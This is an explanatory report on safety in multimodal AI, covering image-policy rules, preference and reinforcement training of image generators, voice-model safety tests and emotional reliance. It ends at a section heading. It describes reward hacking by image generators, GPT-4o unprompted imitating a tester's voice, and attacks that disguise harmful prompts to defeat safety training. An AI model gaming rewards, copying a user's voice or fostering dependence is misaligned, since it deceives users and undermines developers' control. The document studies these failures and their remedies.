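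The clearest rule for several modalities is OpenAI's ban on erotica and extreme gore in text, audio and visual content, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. In a commentary on the rule, the company says it was exploring ways to allow more for adults while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A separate rule prohibits sexual content involving minors in all circumstances.

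The exceptions for context can make a rule that covers every modality work unevenly. Readers see a gruesome passage in an essay about the Battle of the Somme in context, but a gruesome picture made for the same essay is a separate file that somebody can post the next day as a photograph from a current war.

The privacy rule protects private or sensitive information, and its examples involve personal data such as phone numbers and home addresses. It doesn't fit a fabricated picture of a woman at a party, because the picture reveals nothing true about her. The rule on political manipulation forbids content designed to sway particular people or demographic groups, but allows political content for a broad audience. A fake photograph of ballot stuffing aimed at everyone would not violate that rule, which is why OpenAI needs its separate election policies.

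Another rule permits models to transform sensitive material that a user supplies, such as by translating or summarising it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so a new version adds little risk. That is usually right for a translation, but an image edit often adds something that the original didn't contain. The rule forbids adding new disallowed content, so it would exclude making a nude from a clothed portrait. It is less clear about an edit that puts an envelope of cash into a councillor's hand, since neither the portrait nor the envelope is sensitive material. OpenAI also tells its models to assume that users have the right to supply what they upload, but concedes that a model often lacks the context to judge whether they do, so the problem of consent arises here too.

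Copyright raises a similar question about which cases the examples cover. The Model Spec requires models to respect creators and their intellectual property, and illustrates this with song lyrics and a paywalled news article. Neither example helps much with a request for a drawing in the style of a living illustrator, where the model copies no particular work.

OpenAI's document covers stereotypes more fully for conversation than for image generation. In one example, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner ideas, and the model should not infer a cuisine from the clothes. Under the same guidance, voice models should also avoid caricatured accents. An image generator, however, can't avoid stereotypes by declining to guess, because a request for "a Mexican family at dinner" requires it to choose both the clothes and the food.

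These examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified those principles, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and explained how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The summaries mention no new rules on generated pictures or on the use of a real person's likeness, although both updates also made smaller changes. The guidance on false premises would be worth extending to images. A written answer can correct a premise before it continues, but a chatbot that generates a picture of a fraud that never happened would have to put the correction in a message beside the picture.

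OpenAI's more specific decisions about images are spread over other documents. The stylisation rule appears in a post about elections, which also prohibits mass-produced campaign messages, including images and video, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. System cards such as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describe the filters, which in practice determine what is allowed in doubtful cases. Someone who has read the written policy would still have to try many requests to find out which of these cases are allowed.

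Two accounts suggest that other developers' election plans emphasise information more than pictures. Tom's Guide describes measures from Google and Anthropic that direct voters to official sources on registration, polling places and results. *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March to recommend measures against deceptive election content. OpenAI announced its stylisation rule seven months later, when early voting had already begun in many states.

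## How are image and video generators trained on people's preferences?

Written rules like OpenAI's cartoon rule cover only a small part of what people want from a picture. Nobody can list everything that makes one portrait better than another, but most people can say which of two portraits they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and train their models on them, a method borrowed from chatbot training. The mathematics is harder for pictures, and the choices leave out some very important things, such as whether the person shown agreed to be depicted.

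### From choices to a score

Raters see a prompt and two outputs, a and b, and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring a to b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Bradley–Terry model uses the function σ, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) shows how to fit the model by adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

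Suppose the reward model scores picture A at 1.5 and picture B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer A. If 90 out of 100 do, training widens the gap towards 2.2, because the logistic function σ(2.2) is about 0.90.

A score shows only whether a picture is better or worse than the alternatives, because adding ten points to both pictures' scores would change nothing. If raters have to choose between two harmful pictures, one still ranks higher.

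HPS and PickScore are two common reward models for images. Their developers started with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and trained it further on human choices (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). Other rewards don't need human raters. For example, a program can count the objects in a picture or read the lettering on a sign and award points for accuracy.

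### Training the generator on the score

The developer next trains the generator to produce pictures with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving far from its starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, c) − β · KL(p_new, p_start)

Here c is the prompt and x is a picture the generator makes for it. p_new(x) is the probability that the generator being trained makes x, and p_start(x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training makes x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_new(x) / p_start(x)) over pictures made by the generator being trained. It is zero if both generators give every picture the same probability. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

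If training reached the exact optimum, the new probabilities would follow a simple rule, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse what goes wrong:

p_new(x) ∝ p_start(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Training can therefore turn a slight majority preference into a strong default when a prompt leaves details unspecified. In a hypothetical example, a generator asked for a doctor initially draws men and women equally often, and the reward model scores the men 0.2 points higher. That gap means raters would choose the man only 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, training makes men e², or about 7.4, times as likely as women, so 88% of the doctors are men.

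### Diffusion-DPO

Both formulas use the probability of a finished output. A language model can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, so computing the exact probability would require summing over all of them. Methods for diffusion models therefore work on the individual denoising steps.

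One method, Diffusion-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives several reasons to skip the reward model: training with one is unstable and takes a lot of compute, every update needs fresh samples, and the generator can exploit the reward model's flaws.

Diffusion-DPO replaces the probability of a whole sequence with a bound that a computer can estimate one step at a time, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The training program takes the picture the raters preferred, adds a random amount of noise, and asks both the new network and the frozen one to estimate that noise. It does the same with the rejected picture. If E is the squared error of an estimate, the program computes

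d = [E_new(preferred) − E_start(preferred)] − [E_new(rejected) − E_start(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(−β · d)

and adjusts the new network to reduce the loss. In plain terms, the network should get better at denoising preferred pictures, relative to where it started, than at denoising rejected ones.

At the start the two networks are identical, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the error on the preferred picture then falls from 0.12 to 0.10, while the error on the rejected one rises from 0.12 to 0.15. Then d is −0.05, and with β at 20 the loss drops to 0.31. But the loss would also fall if the error rose on both pictures, as long as it rose more on the rejected one.

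Diffusion-DPO assumes that a preference between finished pictures holds at every noisy stage of generation, although a badly drawn hand may come from only a few stages. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes variants that collect or estimate a separate preference for each stage. Diffusion-DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of pictures, so it gets no feedback on new mistakes the model makes during training.

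### Reinforcement learning with Flow-GRPO

Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, because the generator keeps making new pictures and the training program scores them. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) applied it to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that many recent image and video generators use. A flow model learns the direction from noise to picture and follows it in steps. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, but reinforcement learning needs the generator to try different pictures to find out which are better.

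Adding a little fresh noise at each step makes the step a random draw from a bell curve around the network's prediction, whose probability is easy to compute. A correction for the added noise keeps the overall mix of pictures the same.

Training repeats a loop that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in general form. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and a reward R scores each. The program then works out each picture's advantage over the group:

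A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The program makes the steps that led to the best picture more probable and those that led to the worst less probable. For each step it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the step's probability under the updated network divided by its probability when the picture was made. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range around 1, so one lucky picture can't change the network very much. The last term is the same kind of penalty as before. Every step of a picture receives the same advantage, so the program doesn't know which step caused a fault.

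Liu and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. To save time, they used 10 denoising steps during training and 40 afterwards. Training raised the model's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, where a program checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. GPT-4o scored 84%. When they trained the model on lettering instead, its lettering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

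### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

The reward only approximates what people want, so a generator trained hard enough to maximize it will produce images that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in reward while people judge the images to be worse. It is a form of misalignment, since neither the user nor the developer wants the result.

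Flow-GRPO shows how easily training on a reward can make images worse or less varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the model still reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01. In another run, they used PickScore as the reward. Removing the penalty there did not lower the quality measures, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results.

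He and colleagues repeated the GenEval training on the same Stable Diffusion model, without a penalty, and measured the loss of variety. They used a separate vision network to summarise the content of each picture as a set of numbers, called features. The average distance between the features of pictures made for the same prompt fell from 21.84 to 15.6. The score from HPSv3, a newer model of human taste that was not used in the training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

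The kind of damage depends on the reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open unified model that makes pictures token by token, with several rewards. Training with HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours, while training with an object detector led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. With every reward they tried, the model made some malformed pictures, with duplicated limbs or, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

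A test by Hong and colleagues explains why. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one picture as free of such faults and the other as faulty. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score in 108 pairs, about what chance would produce. Aesthetic Score, which rates beauty, did so in only 84. The object detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, because it still detects a chair when the chair has five legs. Training a generator on such rewards therefore does little to discourage these faults.

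Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its beauty rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47. The same training raised the 1-billion-parameter version's realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. The smaller model may have started so low that almost any training helped. GPT-4o gave all these ratings, so they are also only a stand-in for human opinion.

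### Remedies and what they cost

The KL penalty is the standard remedy for reward hacking, but it slows learning because it pulls the generator back towards its starting point even when a change is a real improvement. Liu and colleagues found that training with a well-chosen penalty took longer but reached the same score as training without one, though some prompts still produced reward hacking. Stopping the training early also limits the damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that this doesn't remove the cause.

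GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It compares each picture's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models. If the first rank is much higher, the score is suspect and the picture gets the penalty. This happens to about one picture in ten. GARDO also updates the frozen copy from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't tie the generator to an outdated version of itself, and gives good pictures extra credit if they differ from the others in their group.

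They trained each version for 2,000 steps on GenEval:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Small penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept the high GenEval score and recovered most of the lost quality, though HPSv3 remained slightly below its starting value. The gain in variety is harder to interpret, because GARDO rewards distance between image features and the test measures distance in the same way. Ten portraits of doctors could score well on this test because the rooms differ, even if all the doctors are men.

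He and colleagues also found a fault in the group comparison. Four pictures with scores of 0.400, 0.401, 0.401 and 0.402 get exactly the same advantages as the four in the earlier example, because the program divides by the standard deviation. The generator then learns from differences that are probably noise. Leaving out the division helped only a little. Variety in the GenEval run without a penalty rose from 15.6 to 15.9.

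Another approach is to fix the reward. Hong and colleagues wrote a question asking whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and used software to improve the wording with about 200 labelled examples. An open vision-language model answers the question, and its probability of answering "no" becomes an additional reward, called ArtifactReward. It picked the picture without such faults in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism from 0.47 to 0.66, while its beauty rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Combining HPS with the object detector instead raised realism less, to 0.57.

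ArtifactReward can only correct faults that its question covers, and a generator may develop others. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) proposes training the reward against the generator, using reference pictures, so that the reward isn't a fixed target. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards at intermediate stages of denoising and reports that they reduce reward hacking, but still calls the problem unresolved in diffusion models.

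All the results above are for still images and come from open models less capable than current commercial generators. DanceGRPO, another 2025 method, applies the same kind of training to video. A video reward has to balance realism, smoothness and coherence, and each video sample takes far more computing than an image. According to He and colleagues, it is still unclear whether GARDO can work for large video models, because it has to run additional reward models throughout training.

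### Align Anything

Most preference data covers one or two modalities. In *Align Anything* (December 2024), Ji, Zhou and colleagues released what they describe as the first set of human preferences to cover text, images, audio and video together. It contains 200,000 items, with prompts from 24 existing datasets and responses from 27 models. Raters scored the responses from 0 to 3 on several criteria, such as how well they followed the prompt and, for video, how natural the movement looked. People and AI models also wrote comments on what was wrong with a response and how to improve it.

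The comments were a response to disagreement among the raters. Ji and colleagues had ten people compare 100 pairs for each task:

| Output from a text prompt | Agreement, choices only | Agreement with written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

A choice between two sound clips with no reasons given provides a reward model with very little information, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. One rater may care about the clarity of the recording and another about whether a dog in it sounds realistic. Written reasons helped most where agreement between raters was low.

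To train on the comments, Ji and colleagues first taught a model to write similar ones. That model criticises a new response, the original model uses the criticism to revise it, and the two versions become a preference pair. With Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles text and images, ordinary preference training raised the ImageReward score for generated pictures from −0.80 to −0.65. Training on pairs made with the help of written feedback raised it to −0.46.

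The paper's headline claim, that feedback makes the improvement 5.83 times as large on average, makes the benefit sound larger than it is. On one test of questions about video, ordinary training gained 0.02 points and training with feedback gained 0.28, which is 14 times as much mainly because the first gain was almost zero. The dataset includes preferences about generated video and audio, but the main experiments trained models that answer in text or pictures, so they didn't show that training on those preferences improves a video or audio generator.

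Later image research has mostly used single numbers as rewards, since computing one for every new picture takes little compute. In 2025, for example, researchers adapted GRPO, the language-model method behind Flow-GRPO, to images, video and text-to-speech. Written criticism still has a smaller role, as in ArtifactReward, which depends on a carefully worded question but gives the generator only a number.

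### Training on safety preferences

Developers can also use preferences to make a generator safer, by treating a harmless picture as the winner and a harmful one as the loser. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with Diffusion-DPO and without human raters. A language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts, such as homicide, and rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part. The generator made a picture from each version. Training then made it more likely to produce the harmless picture, even when given the harmful prompt.

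Training cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's failure rate on new prompts of the same kind from 51% to 7%. On I2P, a separate collection of prompts written by people, the rate fell from 36% to 11%. Software that disguises harmful requests raised the original model's failure rate to as much as 67%, but after training the same attack succeeded 12% of the time. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Automated classifiers decided which pictures were unsafe.

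AlignGuard also tested using a plain black picture as the preferred one, which is the closest equivalent to a refusal for a diffusion model. The failure rate was 21%, and ordinary pictures got noticeably worse. Using a similar scene without the harmful part as the preferred picture worked better, perhaps because it changes less of what the generator already does.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and changed the reward instead of the pictures. The reward came from a CLIP-style model, which turns a prompt and an image into lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. The researchers found the direction that separates safe descriptions from unsafe ones, and shifted each unsafe prompt's numbers in the safe direction before scoring. The generator still receives a request for a nude, but gets the highest reward for a picture that fits a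 safer version of the request.

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, mainly on prompts about nudity. On I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, with less violence as well as less sexual content. A program that counts exposed body parts found 31, down from 646, and 27 of those 31 were feet, bellies or armpits. Another version of the method reduced the count to 15, the figure quoted in the paper's summary, but left 33.43% of pictures inappropriate. The main version scored better on GenEval than the original model, but its pictures were less like real photographs, with the distance on a standard measure rising from 37 to 52. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training with generated images.

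*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that monitors the image as it forms, which is meant to stop attacks that begin halfway through generation. These methods change the model itself, so they offer some protection where someone can switch off a filter, though further training may undo them. But a failure rate of 11% or 18% is far too high for a public service to go without filters.

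### What raters can't see

These safety tests cover harms that are visible in the picture, such as blood or nudity, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A reward model receives only the prompt and the picture, so it has to give the same score either way. The criteria Ji and colleagues list for their raters don't mention consent, and even a rater who cared about it would usually have to guess.

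Training on ordinary preferences can make a generator better at fulfilling deceptive requests. Suppose someone asks for a photograph of a councillor taking an envelope of cash, and the generator produces one image with a blurred face and one that looks real. Raters who judge attractiveness and fit with the prompt will choose the second, which teaches the generator to make better forgeries. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for unsafe prompts in general, where a generator that maximises the usual reward learns to produce what the prompt asks for.

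A developer could tell raters that the councillor is real, that the bribe never happened, and that they should pick the output the company ought to return. Raters would then reject both photographs, or prefer a picture of an empty car park. But the finished generator won't have that information when a user makes the request. It can learn that pictures of named people taking bribes are usually a bad idea, but the company could have written that rule down, and the generator will apply it to true accusations as well.

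Truth about general facts is easier to handle than consent. One of Hong and colleagues' test prompts is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, which is mooncakes, and a rater who knows the festival can mark down a picture of anything else. Informed raters could have caught Gemini's Black Nazi soldiers in the same way. But raters can't tell from a picture whether a particular councillor took a bribe on a particular day. *Align Anything* evaluates whether a response obeys logical, physical and scientific principles, and a well-drawn picture of an invented bribe obeys all of them.

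## What changes when the model speaks?

A model that speaks has to choose a voice, an accent and a tone, none of which a written answer needs. Its developer has to decide which choices are acceptable and check whether the model keeps to them. The best documented early case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024. Newer models have replaced it, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains the problems of a speaking model in far more detail than the card for GPT-4o's 2026 successor.

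### From three models to one

HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* describes three generations of ChatGPT's voice feature. In the first, one model turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. This was slow and lost information at each step, but it made safety fairly simple, because the user heard a refusal whenever the language model wrote one, and the third model had a fixed voice.

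GPT-4o replaced the chain with one network that takes in sound and responds with sound, on average 320 milliseconds after the user stops talking. It predicts sound piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, from everything it has heard and said so far, including the user's voice. Because the model now also predicts the voice it answers in, training has to control that voice.

The third generation, GPT-Live, came out in July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or murmur "mhmm". It passes harder questions to a text model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and speaks the answer when it arrives. This partly restores the old division of labour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the text model's safety training applies to the work it does, but the voice model still determines how the answer sounds.

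### Voice, accent, emotion and song

OpenAI gave the model a short list of preset voices, recorded with actors. During training, the instructions at the start of each conversation contained a sample of one preset voice, and the example replies used that voice.

Limiting a model to preset voices doesn't settle every dispute about whose voice it is using. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said that it had used a different actress's voice and had not intended a resemblance. If so, listeners could still mistake the voice for that of someone who had not consented, even though the actress who recorded it had.

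The list has also become less restrictive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices for outside developers. As with pictures, a program can't check whether the person whose voice was used agreed to it.

A model that speaks must also choose an accent. A sentence in Spanish, for example, will have the accent of Madrid, Mexico City or somewhere else. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent. This is mostly a failure of skill, but it means worse service for people who don't speak English. Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live* reports that OpenAI warns of a similar problem with some languages in GPT-Live.

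An emotional voice can make a false claim sound urgent or sincere. Testers got GPT-4o to repeat misinformation aloud and worried that an emotional delivery would make it more persuasive. OpenAI measured how much the voice persuaded more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. A recorded clip in GPT-4o's voice shifted hypothetical party preferences by 6.08%, compared with 7.82% for a clip by a human. Live conversations with the model shifted them by 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for conversations with a person. A week later the model's effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI tested text differently, on opinions about policy, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o persuaded better in speech or in writing.

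Singing raised a copyright problem. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and built filters to detect and block music. For the first limited release, it also told the model not to sing at all. That rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out who owns a song, but it also forbids songs that are out of copyright, such as centuries-old lullabies.

Speech also gives the model more information about the user, so the specification has to cover what the model may say about a speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the words, but it should not identify a celebrity by voice when they say something ordinary. Training raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98% and the rate of correct answers from 70% to 83%.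 GPT-4o was also meant to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to answer questions about accents cautiously. It did so in 84% of tests, up from 60%.

### When the model copied the user

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

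The imitation was misalignment, because the user hadn't requested it and OpenAI had trained the model to keep to its preset voice. Copying a voice well is difficult, so lack of skill doesn't explain it. No fraudster was involved, and the direct harm was probably small, since the user was the only listener. If a model did this on a call with several people, the others could think the person it imitated was speaking.

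The web version of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) links some of these cases to short and often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or car noise. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled. With almost nothing to answer, the model may have continued the whole recording, which contained two voices, instead of replying to it. OpenAI doesn't confirm this explanation or give a rate for the cases it calls "rare".

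As a second safeguard, OpenAI added a classifier that checks the output voice as the model generates it. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the classifier stops the speech and the conversation ends. OpenAI reports the classifier's precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct, and its recall, which is the share of real deviations it caught.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
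|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips, which makes the perfect recall less conclusive. If there were 300 and the classifier missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI also counts only "meaningful" deviations, and it ran the tests itself.

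Precision depends on how common deviations were in the test. If half the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of normal conversations. At that error rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, there would be about 42 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI doesn't say what the real proportion was. It concedes that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

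A company can hold back a written answer or a picture until a filter has checked it, but live speech reaches the listener almost as soon as the model produces it. Even a perfect classifier can therefore stop a voice imitation only after the listener has heard the first syllables.

OpenAI says that early testers of GPT-Live found voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default", before the company added safeguards around the model. Finance.ua reports that the product still uses preset voices and protects against reproducing a real person's voice. The GPT-Live card gives no precision or recall for a voice classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether voice cloning and impersonation have become rarer.

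### Refusals in speech

A model that refuses a dangerous request in writing might comply when the same request is spoken. To test this, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, to convert the prompts from its existing text tests to speech. GPT-4o answered aloud, and a text classifier assessed a transcript of each answer.

The GPT-4o system card reports that 95% of the model's answers were "not unsafe" in text and 93% in audio. The model also avoided unnecessarily refusing harmless requests in 81% of cases in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned in text had carried over to speech.

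But the appendix of the same PDF gives different numbers, and so does the main text of the web version:

| Result | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe, main text of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not unsafe, appendix and web version | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| No unnecessary refusal, main text of the PDF | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| No unnecessary refusal, appendix and web version | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The lower scores may come from an earlier version of the model or of the test. Text and audio scores differ by no more than two points in both sets. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, so a difference that small could be chance. Either set therefore supports the conclusion that refusals carried over, though the failure rate is uncertain.

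It makes sense that refusals carry over from written to spoken requests when both pass through the same layers of a single network. They may not carry over to pictures, since a picture doesn't consist of words.

OpenAI also checked whether the speaker's voice affected how the model followed its safety rules. It generated requests in three of its own preset voices and in 27 other English voices, from men and women in many countries, and found no variation. It didn't run this check in other languages.

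### What a transcript leaves out

The refusal test can detect forbidden words, but it misses harm that comes from how permitted words are spoken. "Take care on your way home" can be kind or threatening depending on the tone, yet the transcript is the same. Except in the voice-cloning tests, OpenAI scored only the text of what GPT-4o said, so the scores would not have reflected background noises, sound effects or a mocking accent.

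The requests were also artificial, because a synthesiser read every prompt clearly and without background noise. Real users mumble, shout, cry and talk over each other. OpenAI acknowledges that intonation, background noise and cross-talk could change the model's behaviour. It also saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when the audio was poor or echoed, or when someone interrupted the model. These conditions are normal in phone conversations, so the scores from clean audio are probably too favourable.

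Some of the synthesiser's mistakes may also have lowered the model's scores. For example, the synthesiser reads mathematical notation and computer code badly, and OpenAI left out or rewrote many prompts containing them. These mistakes matter less in safety tests, where most requests are ordinary sentences.

### Erotic and violent speech

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech more tightly than the same words in text, because speech "may be more evocative or harmful." The GPT-4o system card cites no experiment for this, but the idea is plausible, since hearing a threat is closer to being threatened than reading one is. Speech can also reach people who didn't choose to hear it, such as a child in the same room.

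To restrict erotic and violent speech, OpenAI transcribes what the user says and blocks the reply if its existing moderation model finds erotic or violent language in the transcript. For other forbidden content, OpenAI checks transcripts of both the request and the reply, and blocks only certain severe categories.

Blocking requests based on their wording is crude because it also stops harmless uses, such as a novelist asking to hear a murder scene read aloud. It might also block someone who describes an assault and asks for advice, depending on how the moderation model classifies the description.

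OpenAI notes that it didn't design these safeguards for sounds without words, such as an erotic moan, a scream or gunshots. It had some evidence that GPT-4o refused requests for sound effects in general, so the model's training may have covered part of what the transcript filter missed.

### Tests of the 2026 voice models

For GPT-Live, OpenAI wrote new tests specifically for voice. One set uses recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, and the other uses synthetic speech based on OpenAI's safety policies. The table shows the share of acceptable responses in five of the categories:

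| Category | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |

The improvements look large, but the tests favour the newer model. OpenAI built the first set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly and aimed the second at its likely weak points. A new model with different weaknesses would look better on such tests even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI warns that neither set measures how often failures occur in normal use.

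In tests of emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic speech and slightly worse on real recordings, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI points out that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance develops over many conversations, so the real recordings are the better guide to it.

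Even these tests may not capture tone of voice. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. This doesn't specify whether GPT-Live received the audio or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test could not measure how it responds when a user says "I'm fine" while crying.

The system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. It can steer the model, interrupt it with a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or end the call.

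kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reports that GPT-Live-1.1 and its lighter version generally matched their predecessors in safety tests but did worse in four areas, including mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI ran these tests without the public product's safeguards and said it would investigate the causes of the declines.

### Emotional reliance

People may grow attached to a chatbot with a warm human voice. During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." It thought such remarks seemed harmless but should be studied over longer periods. A lonely person might benefit from the company, or might stop seeking out other people. OpenAI also suggested that a model that always lets users interrupt could affect how people treat each other.

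Attachment is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment, because a user who wants comfort isn't trying to cause harm. If the model encourages dependence against its developer's wishes, that is misalignment. If the developer rewards the model for keeping people talking, the fault is in the specification.

The main experiment comparing text and voice is a trial published in 2025 by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

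The first version of the paper reported that voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. The revised version reported no significant effect of the assigned mode or topic. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse results in every mode.

That last finding doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the mode at random but not the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one at all raised or lowered loneliness. A companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use found that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated among a small group of users.

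Such a small group could matter even if the average effect is zero. HotHardware reports that more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. If one in 1,000 became seriously dependent (a hypothetical rate), that would be 150,000 people. The trial had about 327 participants per mode, so the same rate would produce an average of only about 0.3 cases per mode.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for emotional reliance, introduced for text in 2025, in which a language model checks whether a response breaks the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The test scores responses rather than users, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 18% of users are dependent. A model could pass on every reply and still become someone's only companion, because dependence may come from hundreds of acceptable conversations.

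The trial tested a voice that waited for silence before answering. GPT-Live murmurs agreement while the user is still talking and stays quiet when the user needs time to think, which may make attachment more likely. OpenAI says it will monitor users' emotional reliance on GPT-Live over the long term. Monitoring can identify people who become attached, but without a comparison group it will be hard to show, as it was in the trial, whether the voice caused the attachment.

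## Does safety learned in text survive when image generation is added?

GPT-4o refused spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones, but it answered both in words. Training a language model to generate images as well may weaken its existing refusals in text, and those refusals may not extend to requests for images. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models for both problems in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, using a set of harmful requests called Uni-SafeBench.

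### The Uni-SafeBench test

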